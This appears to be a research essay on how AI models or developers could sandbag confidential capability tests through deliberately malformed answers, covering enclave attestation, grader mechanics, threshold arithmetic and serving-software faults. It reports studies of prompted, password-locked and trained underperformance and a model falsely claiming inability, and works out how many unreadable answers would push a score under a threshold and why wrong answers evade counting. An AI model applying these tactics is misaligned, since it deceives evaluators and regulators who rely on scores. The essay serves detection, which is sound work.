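# Deliberate format failures as a way to sandbag confidential AI capability tests

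## How a confidential test turns a model's output into a score

In a confidential capability test, one organisation (the evaluator) measures what another organisation's AI model can do, and neither sees what the other supplies. The evaluated party supplies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and usually the software that runs them. The evaluator supplies the questions and correct answers, and relies on the score. The model answers the questions inside protected hardware, where a fixed program marks the answers and often releases only the score.

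This arrangement works well against an evaluated party that wants a high score, because the obvious way to raise a score by cheating is to see the questions beforehand. It does much less to stop a party or model that wants a low score. Even a capable model can lose marks by writing answers in a form the marking program can't read. This is a deliberate format failure if the model could have used the required form but avoided it to lower its score. Whether this works depends on the details of how the program turns text into a mark.

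### Why each side keeps its secret

Leaked test questions measure little of a model's ability, because a model trained on them can repeat answers it could not have worked out. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for testing models on private questions, cites a survey of published research in which 42% of the papers might have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by querying them. The survey counted about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, or standard question sets.

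The other reason for secrecy is competition. Companies spend heavily on internal benchmarks and regard them as part of what puts their models ahead, so they don't share them. Rajore and colleagues argue that rivals would still gain from running their models on each other's benchmarks if neither had to reveal anything. The company being evaluated has even more to protect. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, someone has always had to take the risk, because either the company sends out its model or the evaluator sends in its questions.

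A host that both sides trust would solve this. NIST, the US standards agency, is launching such a testbed, where volunteers submit models to run on data they have not seen. But two competing labs may struggle to agree on a host, and two rival governments would probably struggle more. Pure cryptography needs no host, but it is slow. When Rajore and colleagues used a cryptographic protocol to run the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a word-prediction benchmark, each item took 12.3 seconds and the full test needed roughly 199 terabytes of traffic. Protected hardware took 0.0535 seconds per item, compared with 0.0530 on an ordinary trusted machine. Because this overhead is only about 1%, most of the practical work now uses protected hardware.

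### What enclaves and attestation guarantee

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing space whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain how the protection works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. The chip also creates a new encryption key whenever an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who physically probed the memory would see only encrypted data.

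Each party needs to know what the enclave will do with its data, as well as that the operator can't see it. It learns this through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies exactly which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Before sending anything, each party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the statement is fresh (it must contain a random number the party has just supplied), and that the fingerprints match the software it agreed to. If the source code is public and always builds to the identical file, anyone can rebuild it and confirm the fingerprint.

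The evaluated party's own code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator can hardly approve a program it isn't allowed to read. Trask and colleagues let a party black out parts of its code as long as those parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the chain of fingerprints to the test result. In its design, the audit code runs against the model inside the enclave and outputs one aggregated result. The hardware then signs a record tying that result to the hashes of the weights, the code and the questions. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The fingerprint can also cover the system prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service whose attestation policy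 specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt.

All of this proves that these weights ran under this code on these questions, but it is no evidence of how hard the model tried. A model that its developer has trained to do badly on certain subjects will still match its hash. So will a model that writes "about 1.25 thousand" where the test required "1250", because it has not changed its weights or sandbox. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could still help with very advanced models, since a model that tampered with its own weights or sandbox would no longer match its fingerprint and the machine would halt.

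### The double-blind pilot of 2026

Until recently nobody had tried this with sensitive assets. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, rehearsed it with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, using GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. On 27 August 2026 Google published *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced a test of a proprietary model on confidential prompts. Google's partners were OpenMined, the benchmark developer MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

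The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Gemini model. It ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with an enclave mode. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they take from measurements of the H100. They say the main burden is legal agreements and code review.

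This is limited evidence about capability tests. The prompts were meant to draw out hazardous content involving weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* classifies each response as "violating" or "non-violating". That label describes what a model will do, whereas a capability test measures what it can do, so a model that refused every request would do very well under the MLCommons standard but score zero on a capability test.

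AVERI decrypted the outputs, and its staff rather than a fixed program judged them, so a person would have read any garbled answer. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and no score became public.

Trask and colleagues describe gaps in the pilot's confidentiality. Rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts was too large a job for the project, so some proprietary routines stayed in, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also cannot reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report, so the evaluated party remains part of the chain of trust. The pilot is decent evidence that two organisations can bring real secrets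 to one machine and agree to run it, but it provides no evidence either way on whether such a test would catch a model that was holding back.

### Who gains from a low score

van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *AI Sandbagging*, define sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", and they count underperformance by the developer as well as by the model. The word "strategic" matters, since it leaves out a model that is merely weak or confused. They also showed that the thing is feasible. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when prompted to, did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their performance on harmless ones. Other models, after fine-tuning (a short round of further training), hid particular capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. Some could even aim for a specified score.

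The password result is a problem for attestation because an ability missing during the test can return later, even when the tested weights and the weights on sale are the same file with the same hash.

A developer has a motive to sandbag wherever a score decides what it may release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a largely secret American framework for evaluating which frontier models can be released. Under any such rule, a high score on a dangerous capability hurts the developer's business. A state would have the same motive under an agreement with another state that capped what its models could do. Confidential testing would be hardest to replace in that case, because neither government would show the other its model weights or its most sensitive test questions.

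The third candidate is the model itself. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which frontier models underperformed when their prompts led them to believe that high capability would bring shutdown or "unlearning", meaning further training to remove an ability. A model has this motive only if it expects a high score to have bad consequences, and this condition matters in the experiments that Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues report in *Propensities Please* (2026). It is less clear how often models sandbag without being prompted or trained to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found some spontaneous cases, but the experiments of van der Weij and colleagues relied on prompts or fine-tuning. The developer's motive is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on a theory of what a model wants. Whoever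 does the sandbagging, a regulator who relies on the scores will underestimate what models can do.

### One question through the grader

A deterministic grader is a fixed program that extracts an answer from the model's output, normalises it and compares it with the stored answer. Suppose the question is how many lamps there are in 50 crates of 25, and the stored answer is 1250. The prompt contains the question and an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around text. This convention is common in mathematics benchmarks. For example, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope uses it for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model writes a few lines of working, then a final line.

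The first step is *extraction*, in which the program searches the output for the marker and copies whatever is inside. Graders vary in how strict they are about format. The GSM8K code in XTuner, a training library, has a strict mode, in which the number must follow four hash signs, and a flexible mode, which takes the last number it finds. If the code finds no match, it returns nothing, and the output is a parse failure. In a similar library, Oumi, a programmer commented beside the strict pattern that "this also tests the formatting of the model". A strict grader's single score therefore combines arithmetic ability with obedience to a format.

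*Normalisation* rewrites the extracted text in a standard form, so that harmless differences don't lower the score. The grader in OxiBonsai, for example, reads "1,234" as a number despite the comma and treats 42 and 42.0 as equal.

*Comparison* then gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The total is an average. If *z*ᵢ is the mark on question *i* and there are *t* questions, the accuracy is

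(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₜ) / *t*.

Now take three final lines from a model that has done the sum correctly each time, and run them through three plausible graders.

| Final line of the output | Grader that requires the box | Last number found, commas kept | Last number found, commas removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{1250}` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,250 | 0 (nothing extracted) | 0 ("1,250" is not "1250") | 1 |
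| about 1.25 thousand | 0 (nothing extracted) | 0 (reads 1.25) | 0 (reads 1.25) |

Few human markers would fail any of these. One grader fails the second line at extraction, another fails it at normalisation, and a third accepts it. The last line's failure is harder to detect. The two graders that search for a number extract one that is too small by a factor of a thousand, but they record no parse failure, so a count of unreadable outputs would miss it.

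A format failure can also come from the testing setup rather than the model. The *common pitfalls* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing tool, lists several things to check when a score looks odd, including whether the extraction rules fit the model's output format. Serving software can cause the same problem by cutting an answer off before its last line.

### Why an unreadable answer and a wrong one look the same

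Still, a fixed grader suits a secret test well. It gives the same output the same mark every time, and its marking rules contain no secrets, so both parties can read and agree to them in advance and check their hash in the attestation.

Most importantly, the transcripts can stay in the enclave. Releasing them would show the evaluated party the questions, or show the evaluator a lot of the model's raw reasoning. MINT Research reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research treats bulk access to such reasoning as an intellectual-property risk. A score reveals very little by comparison. A mark out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries less than nine bits of information.

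A nine-bit score can't show why a model lost marks. Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the reasons in its log. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, it marks an output without the required pattern as incorrect and labels it "invalid_response_format", and it labels an empty output "no_response". But under the defaults in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, wrong, unusable and missing answers all score 0.0 and stay in the denominator, so the average doesn't distinguish between them. If the log never leaves the enclave, nobody outside will learn that any answers were unusable or missing.

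Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype by putting 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B inside an enclave. They instructed the model, in capitals, to reply with a single letter and no other text. It scored 51.4%, or 57.4% leaving out the answers the program couldn't parse, which implies that about 52 of the 500 answers were unreadable. There is no reason to suspect that the model did this deliberately. Small compressed models often fail to follow instructions, and unreadable answers caused most of the loss in accuracy in an even more compressed version.

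Schnabl and colleagues published both percentages. If the enclave had released only the first, readers could not have distinguished the model they tested from one that formatted everything perfectly and knew 257 of the answers, or from one that knew all 500 and deliberately spoiled 243 of them.

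## What a deliberate format failure is and how far it can lower a score

Whether a format failure counts as sandbagging depends on what the model could have written and why it didn't. A model is sandbagging if it can answer all 500 questions correctly but deliberately misformats 243 of its answers. It isn't sandbagging when a small compressed model unintentionally fails to reply with a single letter, even if the outputs look much the same.

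An output is a deliberate format failure when it meets four conditions:

- *Ability*: the model could have worked out the right answer.
- *Unreadability*: the grader can extract no answer, so the output is a parse failure.
- *Reach*: the model could have given its answer in the required form.
- *Purpose*: the failure occurs because it lowers the score.

### How to establish each condition

A program can tell whether an output is unreadable from the output alone. To judge ability, reach and purpose, an evaluator needs something to compare the output with, because these concern what the model would have done in other circumstances.

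In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They needed to tell a model that was holding back from one that couldn't do the task, and they suggest two comparisons. On their account, a model has the hidden ability if it succeeds on a prompt that means nearly the same thing as the original, or if a copy with slightly different weights succeeds on the original prompt. They offer both as possible heuristics and invite better ones.

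*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at UK AISI in which one team fine-tuned models, some of them to underperform, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. A model counted as a sandbagger only if a password in its input raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points. The difference had to be statistically significant over 100 samples, and the password could give no help with the task. For one model, Oak, the password was the indentation of the text describing its tools. Oak solved more hacking challenges with two-space indentation than with the usual four, although the indentation doesn't affect how hard the challenges are.

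The natural way to judge whether a model was able to use the required format is to check whether it puts its answers in the box when nothing depends on the score. The altered-weights test is too easy to pass here, because a little fine-tuning will teach almost any model to write a box. Passing it shows that the model can learn the format, but not that it could already use it.

Purpose is the hardest to establish. An experiment by Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, suggests a way to test for it. Mistral Large had to look through some files before answering a school maths problem. In one version, the files included a note from a developer warning that doing too well would rule out deployment. In the control version, the developer warned that doing badly would rule it out. Mistral Large underperformed when the warning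 was about doing too well, even though it had been told to do its best.

An evaluator could make the same switch and measure how often outputs are unreadable. If unreadable outputs become more common when a high score has bad consequences, and less common when a low score does, a bad habit is unlikely to be the cause. Such a switch can greatly affect how often a model answers wrongly. Haroen and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 a system prompt telling it to underperform on dangerous-capability tests. The model sandbagged on 43% of data-analysis questions when a note presented them as such a test, and on none without the note.

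The purpose can also be the developer's, even when the system itself has none. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted millions of diesel cars with devices that lowered emissions only during tests so that the cars would pass.

### Outputs that are easy to confuse with it

Suppose again that the question is how many lamps are in 50 crates of 25, and that the prompt requires the answer in a box. Five other kinds of output can lose the model the mark.

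| Kind of output | Example | Why it falls outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | The model openly declines to answer |
| Honest format error | The answer is 1250. | Nothing about the failure aims at a low score |
| Truncation | 50 crates × 25 lamps = | A length limit ended the output early |
| Grader error | `\boxed{1250}`, under a grader that searches for a different marker | The model used the form that the prompt required |
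| Wrong answer in valid form | `\boxed{1520}` | The grader can read it |

Separating refusals from format failures is partly a matter of convenience. Anthropic has published examples in which Claude draws a cute puppy out of text characters but, when asked for "a demonic half-starved zombie puppy", falsely replies that it has no ability to draw in text characters. A grader would find no drawing to mark. A model could refuse in the same way in order to score low, which would certainly be sandbagging. It still makes sense to count refusals separately, because their wording usually makes them easy to recognize and the obvious remedy, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, doesn't fix format failures.

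Unintentional failures are common, so an unreadable or missing output is weak evidence that a model failed on purpose. About 10% of the outputs in the enclave test by Schnabl and colleagues were unreadable. In a coding experiment by Haroen and colleagues, 57 of 400 attempts ended without a score, mainly because of provider errors, budget limits or time limits.

Sorting failures by kind usually requires the transcripts. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) uses a second model as a judge to read each failed attempt, including the reasoning where that is available, and pick one label from a fixed set. "Evasion/Forfeit" covers attempts that decline the task or return an empty result, while "Runaway Overthinking" covers long reasoning that never produces anything usable. These labels describe what happened but not why. If a confidential test releases only a score, failures can be labeled this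 way only if the judge runs inside the enclave.

### Hard cases

A model ends its lamp calculation with 1250 in bold type instead of in a box. The answer is correct, but a strict grader extracts nothing. If the model boxes its answers in ordinary use, it could have boxed this one. But models also use bold type out of habit, so this output is a deliberate format failure only if other evidence shows that the model meant to lower its score. A more forgiving grader would accept the bold answer, so the question of intent would not arise.

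The same model might instead reason its way to 1250 and write `\boxed{}` with nothing inside. A poorly designed grader will extract an empty string, compare it with 1250 and record a wrong answer. It should record a parse failure, because there is no answer to compare. The transcript looks more suspicious than one with the answer in bold type, because it shows that the model found the answer and could produce the required box. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists "correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong final answer" among the signs of sandbagging, and an empty box after correct reasoning is similar. One such output could be a glitch, but fifty, all on questions about the same dangerous subject, would be hard to explain that way.

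Whether an output counts as a format failure depends on the grader. Suppose an output has 1250 in one box and 1520 in another. A grader that reads the last box extracts 1520, so the output is a wrong answer in valid form. A grader that rejects multiple answers extracts nothing, so the output is a parse failure. Rejecting multiple answers is sensible, since otherwise a model could list several candidates and get credit for whichever was right. Similarly, if a grader reads "about 1.25 thousand" as 1.25, the output is not a format failure, even if the model chose the wording deliberately. An evaluator who wants to count format failures therefore has to decide before the test how the grader will handle such outputs.

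When a length limit cuts an answer off, it matters why the answer was too long. A hard question can need more room than the limit allows. But a model that solves the lamp sum in two lines and then pads its output until it hits the limit could have answered in the required form. If the evaluated party chose a limit that it knew was too short, the model may have done its best, and the intent was the party's, as in the Volkswagen case.

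A format failure is hardest to classify when training has pushed the model into bad formatting and the model no longer intends anything by it. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, and they note that such models may have no firm conception of themselves as sandbagging. If the developer trained out correct formatting in order to lower scores, the failure is still deliberate, because the developer intended it. If the model stopped boxing its answers after being trained on casual conversation, the failure is an honest format error with a known cause.

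In an intermediate case, nobody planned the result. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally train a model to sandbag, for example through shallow attempts to remove a dangerous ability that leave it in place. Suppose such training rewarded low scores on weapons questions, and garbled answers were the easiest way to get them. The garbling would exist because it lowered the score, so it would meet the purpose condition as worded. "Deliberate" fits this case awkwardly, but the label is still useful because the evaluator faces the same danger of a score that understates an ability someone could later recover.

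It can also be unclear whether a trained model is still able to produce the required format. If it never boxes its answers in any setting, it may have lost the ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model they tested, so training on a single well-formatted example might restore the boxed answers. That recovery wouldn't prove that the model had been holding back, since the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

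### How many failures it takes

In a hypothetical test of 500 questions, any model that scores 60% or more is restricted. A model with a true ability of 80% would get 400 questions right if it tried. The grader gives zero for any answer it can't parse. To stay below the threshold, the model must score fewer than 300 marks, so it must lose at least 101.

If the failures fall evenly across the test, a share *f* of all outputs is unreadable and the model keeps the remaining share of its right answers:

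score = 0.8 × (1 − *f*)

The expected score drops below 0.6 when *f*, the fraction of outputs that deliberately fail, is greater than 0.25, or more than 125 of the 500 outputs. On average, one failure in five doesn't lower the score because the model would have got that question wrong anyway. The score also varies by chance, by about four marks in either direction, depending on which questions the failures land on.

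If a model places its format failures only on questions it would otherwise have got right, every failure lowers its score. The score is then 0.8 − *f*, which drops below 0.6 when *f* is greater than 0.20, and this takes 101 unreadable outputs.

Both results come from one formula. Write *A* for true ability, *T* for the threshold and *p* for the share of failures that land on questions the model would have got right. The score is *A* − *pf*, so the failure rate has to satisfy

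*f* > (*A* − *T*) / *p*

If the model spreads its failures evenly, *p* equals *A*, here 0.8. If every failure falls on a question it would have answered correctly, *p* is 1. Real models can predict only roughly which questions they can answer, so a model that tries to target those questions will have a *p* between these values. If nine in ten of its failures fall on such questions, it needs to fail on a little over 22% of the test. Targeting therefore reduces the number of failures this model needs by at most about 25 in 500, and the evaluator can estimate the failure rate that should cause alarm without knowing much about how well the model predicts its own correct answers.

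The distance from the threshold matters much more. For the same 60% line:

| True ability | Failures spread evenly must exceed | Failures only on questions it would get right must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 3.2% | 2% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 95% | 36.8% | 35% |

A model far above the threshold has to spoil its answers to over a third of the questions, which anyone who saw the count would notice, but a model just above it can get under with eleven failures on questions it could answer. The unintentional failure rate of about 10% in the test by Schnabl and colleagues would be enough to bring a model with a true ability of 66% below the threshold, or one at 69% if the failures fell only on questions it could answer. Near a threshold, an evaluator therefore can't dismiss a parse-failure rate just because it is ordinary for models of that kind.

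All of these figures depend on unreadable answers being marked zero. If only the readable answers are counted, a model at the 25% boundary that spreads its failures evenly gets 300 of 375 right, which is still 80%. A model at the 20% boundary that fails only on questions it would have got right gets 300 of 400, or 75%. So accuracy on readable answers understates the model's ability only when the failures are aimed, and even then it stays well above 60%.

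### The same loss through wrong answers

A model could lose the same marks by giving wrong answers in the required form. On the lamp question, `\boxed{1520}` loses as many marks as an empty box, so the 20% and 25% boundaries also apply to deliberate wrong answers.

Multiple-choice tests differ slightly because a random guess can be right. With four options, each guess has a one-in-four chance of earning a mark, so the model above would have to guess on more than 36% of questions to fall below 60%. To avoid earning marks by chance, it must know the right answer and choose another, and small models aren't always good at that. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, three small models answered questions with ten options after being told to pick the one least likely to be correct. Two fell well below the 10% that guessing would earn, in one subject to 2.4%. The third, Llama-3-8B, did not fall below 10%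 in any subject.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told the same models to underperform. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, largely because the model settled on a few letters, choosing E for about half of its answers. When Cacioli rotated the options, its accuracy was 72.1% on questions where the right answer was E and 4.3% where it was A. The instruction to underperform had made the model do much better than usual on those E questions. By contrast, an unreadable answer never earns a mark by luck, and the model can produce one without knowing the right answer.

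A test designer can count parse failures without an answer key, because a program needs only the output and the format rule to detect them. The program can run inside the enclave and release one number, which reveals nothing about any question. Deliberate wrong answers are harder to detect. Counting wrong answers gives the same information as the score, and a model that didn't know the answer would also write a wrong answer in valid form. A party that wanted a low score and expected the evaluator to count parse failures would therefore have good reason to prefer wrong answers. That reason disappears if the evaluator releases only the average score.

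### What direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, no published experiment or incident shows a model deliberately lowering its capability score through malformed output. Most sandbagging studies could not have detected such a case, so the lack of examples offers only limited reassurance.

The closest observed case to a deliberate format failure comes from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, both models formatted their answers incorrectly more often when the wording implied that the user was a terrorist or criminal. Accuracy among the correctly formatted answers didn't change. The effect is very unlikely to be chance for the smaller model (p = 6 × 10⁻¹³), less certain for the larger one (p = 0.011), and didn't appear in other model families. One would expect this pattern if the format failures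 were deliberate, but nothing in the prompts suggested that a low score would benefit the model. A half-hearted refusal explains the result at least as well, so it remains unclear whether the models formatted answers incorrectly in order to lower their scores.

In other experiments, the instructions steer models away from malformed output. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical look at claims that AI systems scheme, recounts that the first sandbagging study told the model it "must give a wrong answer" where a right one might reveal dangerous information. Tice and colleagues told some of their models to answer with a single character from the option labels, without punctuation, and to get the vast majority of questions wrong. The prompt in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is stricter, requiring exactly three characters, a letter between parentheses,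 while urging the model to get as many answers wrong as possible. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) supplies a wrong option for the model to use. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a model prompted to reach a set low accuracy does so by answering a simple question wrongly. A model that fully obeys such a prompt gives wrong answers in a valid format, so it produces no format failures.

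Training can have the same effect. Jang and colleagues rewarded some of their models for "correct output formatting and poor task performance". One learned to pick the shortest option on biology questions, and its accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from random guessing even after further training meant to bring the ability out. They trained another with example solutions whose code ran without errors but failed its tests. That model passed about 20% of test cases when a particular import statement appeared in the task, and about 65% otherwise. Jang and colleagues wanted models that seemed to be trying, so their training discouraged deliberate format failures.

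Taylor and colleagues used a less direct method, training their sandbagging models to imitate a weaker one. In an abridged example from their paper, the prompt requires a final line that begins with "ANSWER:". The model correctly counts 11 musical instruments with its password. Without the password, it answers 8, on the required line. The weaker model answers 6 in an ordinary sentence, without that line. Imitation might therefore copy a weak model's formatting mistakes as well as its ignorance, though the formatting mistake didn't carry over in this example.

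Even when a model leaves out its answer, the analysis may discard the run. Haroen and colleagues counted a question as sandbagged only if the submitted answer was wrong and a judge model concluded from the full transcript that the error was deliberate. They excluded runs with no submitted answer and questions the model had got wrong under normal conditions, which left 110 questions before their training and 116 after it, compared with 132 in the normal condition. These totals don't show how many questions were excluded for each reason. If Kimi K2.6 sometimes sandbagged by submitting nothing, the 43% figure omits those runs.

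Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* uses a similar filter. The researchers told Claude models to sabotage machine-learning tasks, then removed runs in which the model failed to finish. One task required a file with one prediction per line and the exact text of each book review, so a submission could easily be malformed. *Below-Chance Blindness* treats refusals as missing data in its main analysis and as wrong answers in a second one. Both analyses reached the same conclusion about whether scores fell below chance, but that reveals little about how many outputs were unusable.

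These exclusions are reasonable because a judge can't decide whether a missing answer is deliberately wrong, and most missing answers have ordinary causes. They become a problem only when someone treats the resulting studies as evidence that models don't sandbag by deliberately failing the format.

Counting malformed answers as wrong, instead of excluding them, hides format failures among ordinary errors. *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, by Bloom and Cooney, describes experiments that label an output as sandbagging when the model is right under a normal prompt and wrong under a prompt to underperform. If the grader marks unreadable answers as wrong, a malformed answer to the second prompt would get the same label as an ordinary wrong one. One prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to do tasks very badly and to fail to follow instructions, which comes closer than most to inviting malformed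 output. The model's success rate on 78 hacking challenges fell from 46% to 26%. In the tricks the update describes, the model still submitted an answer, such as "Fake flag" or an arbitrary string that it had written to a file and then presented as a discovery.

Bloom and Cooney also report a search for sandbagging in UK AISI's real tests. A monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4 searched 2,700 records of cyber and autonomy tests from January to March 2025 for strategic underperformance, awareness of being tested, and refusals that might mask sandbagging. It flagged 12 records as possible sandbagging, all of which human reviewers judged to be false alarms. On about 100 fabricated transcripts, the monitor had caught 84% of the sandbagging. This is some evidence that sandbagging of any kind was rare in the models tested. However, the evidence is now well over a year old, and the monitor looked mainly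 for visible signs of intent, which a bare answer in the wrong format rarely shows. Researchers could get better evidence with little extra work by keeping the runs they now discard and reporting how many outputs were unreadable when the model was trying and when it was holding back.

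## When the software around the model causes the failure

An evaluated party can make a model's answers unreadable without altering the model. The weights only determine how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of one) is. The serving software, which is the code around the weights, builds the prompt, picks the tokens, ends the output and passes it on. One bad setting in that software could lower the party's score even if a matching hash proves that the weights are unchanged.

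The software around a model can reduce its score almost to zero. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open programming model, on BFCL, a standard benchmark of tool calls. A tool call is structured text that a model writes to have the surrounding software do something, such as run a search. The software has to find the call in the output, much as a grader has to find a boxed answer. On a set of simple Python tasks, the model scored 0.00 with the setup that the documentation recommends for the wider Qwen2.5 family and 0.96 with software written for that particular model. The weights, tasks and scoring program were the same both times.

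### Where an answer can get lost

The *prompt template* wraps each question in the markers that the model saw in training, which show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open models on six serving engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. One engine, Ollama, added a start marker to prompts that were already complete. Removing that marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 8.34 points.

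*Sampling settings* control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty by default, which makes tokens less likely to appear again. This is poorly suited to arithmetic, where a model has to repeat the same numbers. Switching the penalty off raised the GSM8K accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model by 11.67 points. These accuracy figures count unreadable answers as wrong, so they don't show how much of the loss came from formatting. Sampling settings matter less on some tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that changing them made no significant difference for four models on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

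The *length limit* is the simplest way to lose an answer. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists several engines' default limits. vLLM stops after 16 new tokens, Hugging Face's Transformers library stops at 20, and Ollama sets no limit. Sixteen tokens is about a dozen words, so a model that shows its working on the lamp question would rarely reach the answer box.

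A *stop rule* ends the output when the model produces a particular token. In *The Benchmark Gap*, the hosting company Fireworks reports that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced its end token in the middle of its reasoning on roughly 1% of the affected kind of request. The output ended before the model called the tool it planned to use, and the user got a fragment or nothing useful. Fireworks fixed this by blocking the end token until the reasoning was over.

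The *output parser* comes last, and it can discard a good answer. In Wang and Sang's experiment, 166 of 200 replies under the documented setup contained text that met the benchmark's own test for a tool call, yet the parser extracted none. Replacing either the template or the parser alone recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196 of 200. Anyone who debugged this setup one part at a time would probably have concluded that the model couldn't call tools.

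The parser also missed more calls from larger models. On a set of coding problems, the mismatched setup reported no calls at any of five model sizes, but the share of replies containing an unread call rose from 0% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. Larger models were more likely to write a recognisable call, so a capability test with this fault would understate the abilities of the strongest models most.

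Some failures happen before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same tool request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, because of a flag in their templates, although the same weights ran under another engine, llama.cpp. The testing program retried, gave up, and saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. A simple analysis of those records would report 0% tool-calling ability for models that never received the request. Fireworks describes a similar fault on the day it launched Kimi K2.5, when an overloaded gateway returned empty replies with a success code.

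### Kimi K2 on vLLM

The best-documented accident of this kind involves Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, and vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor tried to reproduce the results of Moonshot's own service on a benchmark of about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in one configuration and 1,301 in another, all with the structure that the request prescribed. The first run on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

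vLLM logged only 30 malformed calls, but replies that ended normally without a call rose from 2,679 to 3,705, so about a thousand calls were lost. Counting malformed calls would have missed nearly all of these lost calls, because in the log the affected replies looked as if the model had answered without needing a tool.

Most of the failures came from a missing template setting, `add_generation_prompt`, which adds the markers that open the model's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passed on only the settings that a template's code listed by name. Kimi's template code accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without reporting an error. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. The contributor found this by building the prompts by hand and sending them to a lower-level interface,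 which made most of the failures disappear.

Empty text fields caused another problem in conversations that already contained tool calls. When an earlier tool-call message had no text, vLLM turned the blank into a list with one blank item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the code for that list into the prompt.

The parser was also too strict. Kimi's documentation says tool calls should have labels like `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, often because earlier labels in the conversation had that form. vLLM's parser tried to split the label at the full stop and discarded the entire call when there wasn't one. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by rewriting old labels into the standard form before passing them to the model.

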